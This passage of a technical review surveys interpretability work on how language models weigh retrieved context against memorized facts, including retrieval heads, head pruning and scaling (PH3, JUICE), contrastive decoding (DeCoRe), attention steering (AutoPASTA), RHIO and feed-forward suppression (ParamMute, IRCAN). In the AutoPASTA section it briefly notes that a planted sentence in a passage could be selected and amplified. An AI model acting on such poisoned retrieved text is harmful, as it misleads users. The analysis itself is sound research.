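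The directions had mixed effects on other long-context tasks. Performance improved in 34 of 48 combinations of model, task category and prompt length, but this counts a combination as improved if either adding or subtracting the directions helped, at the better of two settings for the number of heads. Someone using the method on a new task would have to find out whether to add or subtract them.

### A fixed set or a changing one

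All these rankings average over many tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying criterion to one generated token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying at a typical step of the needle test, but the set kept changing, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at some point.

Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the top 20 heads, using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The average similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. These values look low partly because the sets differ in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, a value of 0.35 for sets of 13 and 20 corresponds to eight or nine shared heads, well over half of those active. Extending the fixed list to 100 heads lowered the similarity to 0.12. With only 13 active heads, the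 similarity to a list of 100 can't exceed about 0.13, so the longer list must contain nearly all of them. Lin and colleagues instead take the drop as evidence that even a long list misses most of the active heads.

Lin and colleagues' masking experiment is better evidence for a changing set of copying heads. At each step they ran the model once, identified the heads that were copying, masked them and generated the token again. Llama-3.1-8B then failed nearly every needle test, whereas masking an equal number of heads from the fixed list caused only some failures. When they masked the active heads progressively, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero by the time they had masked 20, even though several heads from the fixed list started to copy in their place. The comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers chose it based on the token the model was about to produce. But it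 still shows that masking a fixed list leaves other copying heads in place.

In a test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, a small network predicted the five most useful heads at each step. The model could then use only the text around the tokens those heads attended to. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer to 45.6 per cent of questions, compared with 39.8 per cent using five fixed heads and 25.2 per cent with no context. The advantage over fixed heads was less than two percentage points in three other models, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better (42.8 per cent against 38.4).

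### Pointing to the source

If a head attends to the words that the model is copying, its attention can serve as a citation. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for such a head by mapping circuits, the sets of components and connections that produce a behaviour. They built one set of prompts that Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 answered from context and another that the models answered from memory. They then patched in activations from a run with an unrelated subject and answer, and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell.

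Disabling about ten heads removed almost all of the answer's probability when the answer came from the context. For answers from memory, this took more than 30 heads, and feed-forward layers mattered more. The context and memory circuits shared few components. Disabling the context circuit also lowered accuracy on NQ-Swap, Natural Questions and HotpotQA far more than disabling a random circuit did, so the result extends beyond the prompts that Basu and colleagues built.

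In each model, one head in the context circuit attended sharply to the answer in the passage. An attribution method based on this head treats the text around its strongest attention as the source of each answer token. The method identified sources more accurately than asking the model for a citation or searching for the passage sentence most similar to the answer, and it required no extra run of the model.

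Kahardipraja, Achtiba and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, measured a head's influence without relying on attention weights. They started from the answer's logit and worked backwards through the network, dividing it among the components that contributed to it. Unlike direct logit attribution, this method includes what a head contributes through later layers. If $R_h$ is the positive relevance that head $h$ receives, they ranked heads by

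$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{false passage}}[R_h(\text{context answer})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}[R_h(\text{true answer})]$$

The researchers called the 100 heads with the highest values "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest values "parametric heads". The false passages came from NQ-Swap.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 20 in-context heads hurt answers from a passage about as much as removing 100 retrieval heads chosen by attention. Heads selected on NQ-Swap had similar effects on TriviaQA. Removing parametric heads mostly hurt answers given without a passage. The two groups' roles were not fully separate, because removing in-context heads also reduced accuracy without a passage.

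Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads by function. Some, which they call task heads, process the question, mostly in the middle layers, while others retrieve the answer in later layers. To test the task heads, they recorded the heads' outputs on a question about one detail of a person's biography, such as their birthplace, and inserted those outputs into a prompt with another person's biography and no question. Llama gave the same kind of detail about the second person with a recall of 94.75 per cent, against 18 per cent with outputs from random heads. Removing an in-context head can therefore lower accuracy because the model no longer processes the question properly, even if it could still copy the answer.

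To test the retrieval heads, the researchers hid a poem's title in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. Llama then reproduced the title with a recall of 93.45 per cent, compared with 15.94 per cent when random heads were used instead. The researchers also trained a probe on the retrieval heads' outputs to classify answers as coming from the passage or from memory. Across three models, the probe scored a randomly chosen passage answer as more likely to be from the passage than a randomly chosen memory answer 94 to 98 per cent of the time. It also used the heads' attention to find the position of the copied token, and was correct in 84 to 97 per cent of cases.

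### When memory also has an answer

Wu and colleagues chose needles and recent news articles so that the model could not answer from memory. A correct answer therefore had to come from the prompt, but the model also had no competing answer in memory. Zhu and colleagues used relevant documents that are true, so memory and context usually agree. They suggest that focus directions could switch a model between the two sources, but they did not test this on cases where the two conflict.

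A model does not always give the answer that its attention heads pick out in the passage. When the models tested by Basu and colleagues answered from memory, the head used for attribution still attended strongly to the substituted answer in the passage. Increasing attention to the substitute in the context circuit's main layers made the model give it in 92 per cent of these cases. Replacing the outputs of the main feed-forward layers in the memory circuit with their averages did so in 68 per cent. However, the researchers got answers from memory by replacing the real answer with something implausible, such as a dash in place of "Seattle", which is an easier test than a passage that names the wrong city.

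Kahardipraja and colleagues used plausible false passages and found that removing parametric heads made the model answer from the context slightly more often. But their ranking of heads compares prompts that have a false passage with prompts that have none. It doesn't compare conflicts where the model answers from the context with conflicts where it answers from memory.

On the needle test, masking the retrieval heads removes the model's only source for the answer, so the model makes up an answer. With the Poland prompt, the model would still have Warsaw memorized after the same change. It might switch to Warsaw, still answer London through other heads, or name a third city, and a needle score can't predict which.

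## Removing, scaling and reweighting attention heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) ablated attention heads in eight models, using prompts like the Poland example. Their method, PH3, removes the heads that draw on one source so that the model answers from the other. It assumes that a head plays the same role in every prompt, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

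### Scoring heads by path patching

Jin and colleagues first looked for where the two answers enter the computation. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, they blocked attention from the last position to one part of the prompt at a time. The last position took in information from the question first, then from the false statement in the middle and late layers. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false city made the memorized answer more probable, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same statement made it less probable. The model was therefore partly using the country's name to recall the real capital.

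When a prompt contained both a true statement and a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6 per cent of the time, but the blocking experiments suggested that it was copying this answer from the true statement, not recalling it. The template always put the true statement first, so its position may explain part of the preference.

To score individual heads, the researchers used path patching, a form of patching that isolates one component's own contribution. The context score of a head takes three runs:

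1. Run the model on a conflict prompt that it answers from context, and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder replaces the false city, and record the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

Fixing the other heads prevents them from reacting to the change. If $P$ is a probability in the original run, $P_h$ the probability after patching head $h$, $a_c$ the context answer and $a_m$ the memorized answer, the score is the average over many prompts of

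$$S_c(h) = \big(P(a_c) - P(a_m)\big) - \big(P_h(a_c) - P_h(a_m)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives London a probability of 0.6 and Warsaw 0.3. If patching a head changes these to 0.4 and 0.45, its score is 0.3 − (−0.05) = 0.35, and the head supports London. If patching another head changes them to 0.7 and 0.2, its score is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the head works against London. The memory score, $S_m$, swaps the two answers. It uses prompts that the model answers from memory, and the placeholder replaces the country instead of the city. The third step needs a separate run for each head, so scoring GPT-2 XL takes 1,200 patched runs per prompt.

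### How far pruning moved the answers

Jin and colleagues pushed a model towards the context by setting the heads with the lowest context scores to zero, and towards memory by doing the same to those with the lowest memory scores. They used 200 development examples to choose what share of heads to prune, from 1 to 15 per cent. Pruning 5 per cent, or 60 heads in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well.

The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and two sizes each of OPT, Pythia and Llama 2. The researchers kept only the capitals that a model could recall without context. The table shows the average percentage of answers from the intended source across the eight models:

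| Intervention | Memory answers when pushing towards memory | Context answers when pushing towards context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 20.8 | 85.3 |
| PH3 | 93.7 | 88.8 |
| PH3 and instruction | not tested | 98.4 |

Telling the model to use the context worked almost as well as pruning, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Telling it to ignore the context backfired. These are older models with little or no training in following instructions, so current chat models might respond differently.

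The result for memory is more surprising. Yu and colleagues had reached only 50 per cent by amplifying a memory head in Pythia, but Jin and colleagues achieved a much higher rate by removing the heads that opposed the memorized answer.

The researchers scored heads only on capitals, then tested the pruned models on other relations and on false statements that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short documents. On questions about official languages, pruning raised Llama-2-7B's memory answers from 18.8 to 73.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the heads are universal, but some of their results don't fit this. On questions about continents, pruning OPT-1.3B to favour the context reduced context answers from 80.8 to 44.1 per cent. Memory answers fell to 1.6 per cent, so more than half of the answers matched neither source. When Llama-2-13B was pruned to favour memory, 43 per cent of its answers to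 the same questions matched neither.

A more realistic test used 1,000 Natural Questions items, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. Jin and colleagues report that the share of questions whose correct answer appeared in the output rose by an average of 6.2 points, which matches the result for pruning combined with an instruction. Pruning alone added about 4.8 points across the three models tested, and the instruction alone added about 2.4.

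### Heads that change roles

Li and colleagues questioned whether heads have fixed roles. They used the ParaConflict data, which contains terse false statements and coherent false passages. In Gemma-2b, they zeroed the attention or feed-forward output of one layer at a time and measured the probability of the true capital. Without context, nearly every removal lowered this probability. The effects were mixed after the terse statement, and nearly every removal raised the probability after the coherent passage.

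Part of this pattern follows from the starting points. After the coherent passage, the true answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so it could hardly fall. The results for individual heads are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after a terse statement, and removed the same heads after a coherent passage. The table shows the change in that probability:

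| Head removed | Terse statement | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The paper calls these "context heads" because removing them helps the context answer. In the more common usage, they act as memory heads after the terse statement, and the last two act as context heads after the passage. Li and colleagues call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that an influential head can contribute to both sources, and which one it favours depends on the residual stream it receives. The reversal shows that a head can favour different sources on different prompts, but not that it carries both answers on the same prompt.

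The effects of removing heads were also not additive. The researchers ranked heads whose individual removal made the true answer more probable, then removed several together after a coherent passage. Removing the top head raised the probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Removing an early head changes the input of later ones, so a later head that had been helping the context answer may start to help the memorized one, and removing it then makes the memorized answer less probable. Path patching can't detect this because it tests each head while holding the others fixed, whereas pruning removes many heads and lets the outputs of the rest change.

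Fouilhé and colleagues take these findings to mean that intervening on a single head, as Yu and colleagues did, may not steer a model robustly. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a study of instruction tuning, still uses the distinction between memory and context heads, and checks the heads by path patching.

### A small model of the conflict

Li and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified transformer that has two layers, one head in each and no feed-forward layers. The first head enables the second to copy by induction. The second head also attends to a subject such as Poland and writes the stored answer. When a prompt triggers both copying and recall, the model answers from memory if

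$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the second head attends to the token to be copied and to the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes the copied answer and the stored answer. If the inequality is reversed, the model answers from context.

Suppose that copying dominates, and the second head adds 0.8 to London's score and 0.2 to Warsaw's. Removing either head lowers London's score, so both look like heads to remove. The following invented numbers show what the second head's position then contributes:

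| Intervention | London | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Remove the first head | 0 | 1.0 |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first head and subtract the second head's original output | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Once the first head is removed, the second can no longer locate the token to copy, so it outputs the memorized fact, Warsaw. Removing the second head as well deletes Warsaw, the answer the researcher wanted. Subtracting the output that the second head produced while the first was still in place removes mostly London, the copied answer, and leaves most of Warsaw.

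Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of this kind can solve both recall and copying perfectly. They also prove that training can produce the second head, but only if the first head is already perfect, attention is linear and the token vectors are exactly orthogonal. The proofs show that one head can acquire both functions, but not that the heads in Gemma acquired them this way.

### Running the model twice

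The subtraction in the last row is the basis of JUICE, short for "Just Run Twice". In the first stage, Li and colleagues scale each head up and down and measure how the probability of the desired answer changes, using as few as four examples, each in several conflict types. They discard any head that has a negative effect in any type. For each direction of scaling, they keep the top five heads in smaller models or the top ten in larger ones.

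In the second stage, the model processes the prompt once while the researchers save the outputs of the selected heads. During a second run they add a multiple of each saved output:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{second run}} + \beta \, h_{\text{first run}}$$

A positive $\beta$ strengthens the head's original contribution and a negative one removes or reverses it. Li and colleagues use a validation set to choose two values of $\beta$, one for each group of heads, so the method needs labelled data beyond the four examples.

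The heads were selected using examples about capitals and tested on all six relations in ParaConflict. The table gives the average accuracy on the true answer, in per cent. "One pass" uses the same heads as JUICE but scales them during a single run.

| Model | False context | No change | PH3 | One pass | JUICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | Terse | 11.3 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
| Gemma-2b | Coherent | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
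| Llama-2-7B | Terse | 25.9 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Coherent | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Terse | 11.0 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Coherent | 0.4 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |

PH3 did about as well as JUICE on terse statements in Llama-2-7B. On coherent passages, even the one-pass variant of JUICE beat PH3 in all three models. Much of this improvement probably comes from selecting heads that work in every conflict type. JUICE's second run added another 11 to 21 points on these passages. In Gemma-2b, JUICE left accuracy without context almost unchanged, whereas pruning with PH3 lowered it from 78.1 to 61.2 per cent.

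Llama-3-8B's accuracy with JUICE still depended on how the prompts were worded. It fell from more than 84 per cent to about 71 per cent in both conflict types when Li and colleagues drew the prompts at random from several paraphrased templates.

JUICE also pushed models towards the context when its heads were selected on a task from MemoTrap, a test that instructs the model to end a well-known phrase in an unusual way. For example, the model has to finish "Better late than" with "early". In Llama-3-8B, the average score over NQ-Swap and four MemoTrap tasks rose from 43.4 to 66.8 per cent. The largest gain was on proverb endings, the task used to select the heads, where the score rose from 24.5 to 75.4 per cent.

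JUICE had weaker results on NQ-Swap, the test closest to a RAG system. It raised Llama-3-8B's score from 18.5 to 35.3 per cent, barely more than the 34.7 per cent for context-aware decoding (CAD). CAD, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the model with and without the context and favours tokens that the context makes more probable. It uses no information about heads, yet it beat JUICE on NQ-Swap by 11 to 24 points in three of the six models.

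### Contrasting a model with a weakened copy

CAD gets its comparison by removing the context. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, kept the context and weakened the model instead. They ranked heads by their retrieval score on needle tests and masked the top ones in a copy of the model. At each token, they ran the normal model and the masked copy and combined the two probabilities:

$$p(x_t) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x_t)\big]$$

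The masked copy is less able to use the prompt, so the tokens it favours are less likely to have come from the prompt, and the formula lowers their probability. Suppose the normal model gives London a probability of 0.4 and Warsaw 0.6, while the masked copy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.67$, London's probability rises to about 0.69 and it becomes the answer.

In the main version of the method, $\alpha$ is the entropy of the normal model's prediction, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the possible tokens and near zero when the model is confident. The correction is therefore weak whenever the model is confident, even if its answer is memorized and contradicts the document.

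Gema and colleagues compared DeCoRe with CAD on NQ-Swap and on Natural Questions with an unaltered passage. The scores are percentages of answers that contain the expected phrase:

| Method | Llama-3-8B, swapped | Llama-3-8B, unaltered | Llama-3-70B, swapped | Llama-3-70B, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 60.6 | 69.7 | 76.1 | 71.1 |
| CAD | 74.2 | 69.8 | 84.7 | 71.8 |
| DeCoRe | 66.1 | 70.7 | 79.8 | 72.7 |

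Both models are instruction-tuned. CAD worked much better than DeCoRe when the passage contradicted memory, and slightly worse when it did not. DeCoRe can also be used on tasks with no separate context to remove. On MemoTrap, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 65.9 to 74.1 per cent.

The account behind the method is incomplete. On both kinds of Natural Questions passage, accuracy tended to fall as more retrieval heads were masked, although it stayed above that of the normal output. If masking only made the copy worse at reading, masking more heads should sharpen the contrast and not lower accuracy. The method made little difference on questions without context, and Gema and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads may not play a primary role in recalling facts.

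### Raising attention on a chosen sentence

The most effective attention increase that Zhu and colleagues tested required the relevant document to be labeled. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoPASTA, a method in which the model identifies the relevant text itself. The model is first prompted to pick the sentence in the context that best supports an answer. A small second model then finds the most similar sentence in the original text, in case the first model misquoted it. Finally, the first model answers the question while selected heads attend more strongly to that sentence.

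The researchers shift attention to the chosen sentence by subtracting a constant $\delta$ from a head's match score for every token outside it, before the scores become weights. They set $\delta = \log 100$, which divides those tokens' weights by 100 before all the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A sentence that had 5 per cent of a head's attention now has $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0095)$, or about 84 per cent.

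The researchers used 1,000 questions with known answers from each dataset to find which heads to adjust. Testing every head in Vicuna-7B would take 1,024 evaluations, so they first adjusted all the heads in one layer at a time, then tested individual heads in the best six layers. This took 224 evaluations in total.

Tests of AutoPASTA on Natural Questions and HotpotQA averaged exact matches and word overlap with the correct answer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 47.8 when answering directly, 48.4 when the prompt repeated the chosen sentence, and 56.3 with AutoPASTA. The reported gain over repeating the sentence was 7.95 percentage points.

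Selecting the sentence accounts for only a small part of this type of gain. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raising attention to the whole context increased exact matches on HotpotQA from 42.6 to 54.9 per cent, and restricting it to the chosen sentence raised them to 58.1. Some of the improvement may also come from how the answers are phrased, because a correct answer in a full sentence fails an exact match, and Vicuna-7B often answered in full sentences without AutoPASTA.

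The search for heads was also imprecise. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 33.5 per cent of answers exactly right with heads chosen on that dataset and 41.2 per cent with heads chosen on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads generalize, but it also means that searching on Natural Questions did not find the best heads for Natural Questions.

The main tests of AutoPASTA supplied passages known to contain the answer. With the correct passage alone, AutoPASTA raised Vicuna-7B's exact matches on Natural Questions from 5.9 to 15.4 per cent. With four retrieved passages added, it raised them from 2.5 to 6.8 per cent. The tests did not include false passages. If a passage contained a planted sentence that seemed to answer the question, the model might well choose that sentence, and AutoPASTA would then increase attention to it.

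*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) adjusts the strength of the context during generation. A small classifier predicts whether the context conflicts with the model's memorized facts, based on how each head divides its attention between the context and the text generated so far. The method increases attention to the context only when the classifier predicts a conflict.

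*Resonant Context Anchoring* (2026) describes a method that amplifies signals from the context when they match the query. The method raised Llama-3-70B's score on a measure of factual consistency in summaries only from 61.32 to 61.72. Llama-3-8B normally scores 60.62 per cent on NQ-Swap, which the paper interprets to mean that the model relies on memory in roughly 40 per cent of cases, but some of those answers may match neither the context nor the memorized fact.

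### Training on answers from a weakened model

Researchers can also mask heads to produce training data. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied answers of a paragraph or more, which have to combine several documents. In Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, masking more retrieval heads, up to 100, made these answers less faithful, while masking random heads had no significant effect. The masked models made errors similar to those of the unmasked models, most often incomplete answers.

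Their method, RHIO, uses this resemblance. The researchers mask the top 100 retrieval heads to generate unfaithful answers, then train the full model on these along with faithful ones. One tag marks the start of a faithful answer and another the start of an unfaithful answer, so the model learns to produce either kind on demand. When it answers a user, it runs once with each tag. The final logits are

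$$z = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{faithful}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{unfaithful}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. This resembles the DeCoRe formula, but the unfaithful prediction now comes from training, so nobody has to mask heads while the system is in use.

Huang and colleagues combined five datasets into GroundBench, a test in which the documents contain enough information to answer each question. A checking model judged whether the documents supported each statement in an answer. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 73.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.4 with RHIO, close to GPT-4o's 82.3. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 74.4 to 83.8. Both models gained 9.4 points, which the paper reports as improvements of about 12.8 and 12.6 per cent relative to the fine-tuned scores.

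More faithful answers sometimes included fewer of the expected claims. On questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, the smaller model's answers included 47.9 per cent of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.1 per cent with RHIO. A model can raise its faithfulness score by leaving out statements it can't support, which is useful in some settings but doesn't make the answer more complete. GroundBench contains no deliberately false documents, so the scores don't measure how the trained model would handle a conflict between a document and its memory.

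### What each method requires

All five methods need access to the model's weights and internal activations, so a developer who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use them. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Data with labels | Use during generation | Choices for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH3 | Conflict prompts and 200 development examples | One run, with some heads set to zero | Heads and share to prune |
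| JUICE | About four examples in several conflict types, and a validation set | Two runs | Heads and two scaling factors |
| DeCoRe | Needle tests, no conflicts | Two runs, one with masked heads | Heads and number to mask |
| AutoPASTA | 1,000 questions with answers | An extra generation to choose a sentence, then one run with adjusted attention | Heads and number to adjust |
| RHIO | Questions with documents and faithful answers | Two runs of the trained model | Heads to mask and further training |

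PH3 takes the least compute to run once someone has found the heads. DeCoRe needs no examples of conflicts, which makes it easier to set up for a new model. Only PH3 and JUICE have a setting that pushes a model towards memory, and with both, a person has to decide in advance which source to trust.

The published scores can't be used to rank all five methods. Even when two papers use the same dataset, their baseline scores can differ widely. Llama-3-8B scored 18.5 per cent on NQ-Swap in the tests by Li and colleagues, who used the base model, and 60.6 per cent in those by Gema and colleagues, who used the instruction-tuned version and accepted any answer that contained the expected phrase. JUICE raised the first score to 35.3 per cent and DeCoRe raised the second to 66.1 per cent, so neither the final scores nor the gains show which method works better.

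## Interventions on feed-forward layers and single neurons

Most methods that act on attention heads try to make a model use its context more. Another approach weakens the feed-forward layers, which probably store most of the memorized facts, without changing attention. This should make the memorized answer less likely, whatever the context contains.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memory

This approach rests on an account by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons, each with a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The layer compares every key with its input $x$, and an activation function $f$ turns each match into a coefficient. Leaving out constant terms, the output is the sum of the value vectors, weighted by these coefficients:

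$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here is an invented layer with three neurons, processing the last position of the Poland prompt:

| Neuron | Coefficient | Effect of its value vector on London minus Warsaw | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −1.6 |

The layer favours Warsaw by 1.6. Setting the whole layer to zero removes that advantage. Multiplying only neuron 2 by seven reduces it to 0.4.

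Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 sampled keys, they found the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best, and graduate students identified a recurring pattern for every key. In lower layers the matching texts often ended in the same word, while in upper layers they shared a topic, such as television shows.

The evidence about values is weaker. In the top layers, a value vector's highest-scoring word matched the next word in the text that best fit its key in up to 3.5 per cent of cases. That is well above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but most values did not match. A typical input also activated 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual neuron. A fact like Poland's capital is therefore unlikely to be stored in one neuron.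 *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls knowledge retrieval only "one interpretation" of these layers.

If feed-forward layers supply the memorized answer, Warsaw, and attention heads supply London from the text, reducing the feed-forward layers' output should make the model answer London, without anyone first having to locate the relevant sentence. This works cleanly only if the feed-forward layers do little besides supplying facts.

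### Choosing layers by their activity

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, chose which layers to weaken by counting active neurons. For token $i$ at layer $l$, the activation ratio is the share of the layer's $d_m$ neurons whose coefficient $a$ is positive:

$$R^l(x_i) = \frac{1}{d_m} \sum_{j=1}^{d_m} \mathbb{1}[a_{ij}^l > 0]$$

The ratio for a response is the average over its tokens. In the invented layer, it is 2/3. The count does not reflect the size of each coefficient or which answer the neuron promotes, so neuron 2, which pushes towards London, counts as much as neuron 1. In Llama 3, coefficients can be negative, so a neuron counted as inactive may still contribute.

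To compare faithful and unfaithful responses, the researchers built the CoFaithfulQA benchmark from six question-answering datasets. They asked each question five times without a passage and kept the question if the same answer came back at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then judged whether that answer conflicted with a passage containing the correct one, and the response counted as unfaithful if both found a conflict.

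In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unfaithful responses had a higher activation ratio in a narrow band of layers past the middle of the network. Most other layers showed little difference. The same pattern appeared within single datasets and in two larger models, typically at 60 to 85 per cent of the network's depth. In the standard account of recall, early layers add facts about a subject to the subject's position. The layers in this band come well after those, so they may reinforce a retrieved answer rather than store it.

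The comparison is hard to interpret because the model gave the labeled answers without seeing the passage. "Faithful" means that the recalled answer agrees with the passage, and "unfaithful" means that it is wrong. The extra activity could accompany mistaken recall or harder questions, and not necessarily a tendency to override a document.

### What suppression adds to the correlation

Huang and colleagues tested whether the selected layers help cause unfaithful responses, because higher activity during these responses would not establish that, even with better labels. They multiplied the coefficients in those layers by a constant $\lambda$. The lower they set $\lambda$, the less probable unfaithful responses became, and at $\lambda = 1.25$ these responses were more probable than normal, so the layers do help produce them.

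Suppressing several layers might make almost any text less probable, so the faithful responses are an important control. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether suppression made these responses more probable or slightly less probable. Either way, the unfaithful responses lost more probability. The experiment also changes a layer's whole output, whereas the original comparison found a difference in the number of active neurons. It therefore shows that these layers matter, but not that their extra activity causes wrong answers.

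The full method sets the eight layers with the largest activity gap to zero, a quarter of the 32 in Llama-3-8B, and then trains the model on 32,580 questions with passages. One part of the training rewards the correct answer $y$ given the question $q$ and the context $c$. The other part adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\big)$$

The penalty disappears only when the answer is at least $e^\gamma$ times as probable with the passage as without it. During training $\gamma$ rises from 1 to 5, so the required factor rises from about 2.7 to 148. A model can meet this target by using the passage better or by giving the answer a lower probability when the passage is absent.

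The table gives average results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the CoFaithfulQA questions where memory conflicts with a correct passage, in per cent:

| Version | Context answers | Memory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Both (ParamMute) | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Both, with random layers suppressed | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Both, with attention suppressed instead | 68.4 | 6.8 |

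Suppression works without training, but after the training it adds almost no context answers and removes less than one point of memory answers. Suppressing the selected layers gave about two points more context answers than suppressing random ones, which modestly supports the researchers' selection method. Suppressing ten layers instead of eight sharply reduced context answers.

On ConFiQA, whose passages are false, ParamMute raised the average share of context answers from 22.5 to 69.8 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions with passages reached 67.1 per cent, so most of the gain doesn't require suppression. KAFT, an earlier method that trains on both true and altered passages, reached 71.0 per cent but gave slightly more memory answers than ParamMute.

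Huang and colleagues also read 50 of ParamMute's errors on CoFaithfulQA. Eleven were memorized answers, and the model repeated eight of these in all five further attempts. Another 34 were partial matches or came from mistakes in the dataset's labels, so the scores understate how often the model used the passage.

### Amplifying neurons that respond to context

A single feed-forward layer may contain some neurons that support the context and others that support memorized facts, like neurons 1 and 2 in the invented layer. *IRCAN* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) looks for the neurons that help a model use its context and strengthens them.

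They scored neurons with integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive an output is to a component as the component changes from one value to another. They first recorded a neuron's activation with the question alone, $v_q$, and with the context added, $v_{c,q}$. They then ran the model on the full prompt while moving that activation from the first value to the second in 20 steps. If $P(v)$ is the probability of the context answer when the activation is $v$, the score is

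$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) = (v_{c,q} - v_q)\int_0^1 P'\big(v_q + \alpha\,(v_{c,q} - v_q)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Suppose the context raises a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 1.2, and each unit of activation in that range adds 0.06 to London's probability. The neuron's score is then 0.06, the part of London's probability that depends on the neuron's response to the context.

For each example, the researchers listed the 20 neurons with the highest scores. They then took up to 16 neurons that appeared on the most lists and multiplied their weights by a factor between 2 and 20. They chose the number of neurons and the factor using half of the data and tested on the other half. Most of the neurons on the lists were in the top layers.

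On MemoTrap, Llama-3-8B gave the unusual ending that the prompt requests in 47.8 per cent of answers, up from 20.3, and the familiar ending in 20.7 per cent, down from 53.3. Context-aware decoding alone produced the requested ending in 39.7 per cent of answers, and the two methods together produced it in 54.4 per cent. In Gemma-2B, the requested ending rose by only 1.5 points, although the familiar one fell by 5.5, so most of the lost familiar endings were replaced by answers that were neither familiar nor requested.

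Amplifying random neurons barely changed accuracy, so the choice of neurons matters on this task. But MemoTrap tests whether a model obeys an instruction about one word, which is different from trusting a document about a fact. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions with a ChatGPT-written explanation that supports a wrong option. On one set of these, amplifying the selected neurons raised the share of cases in which Llama-2-7B-Chat followed the explanation from 55.0 to 76.1 per cent. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share rose only from 57.4 to 57.9 per cent, while rewording the question to ask for an opinion brought it to 73.8.

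In *SCoNE*, Kim and Park (2026) repeated the method on seven question-answering datasets with five retrieved documents per question. Average accuracy rose from 55.1 to 57.0 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not improve in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (54.8 per cent before, 54.7 after). They argue that some high-scoring neurons respond to any document, useful or not. Their own method also requires a neuron's score to differ from its average over the previous three examples, and it raised accuracy to 58.9 per cent in Llama and 55.7 per cent in Qwen.

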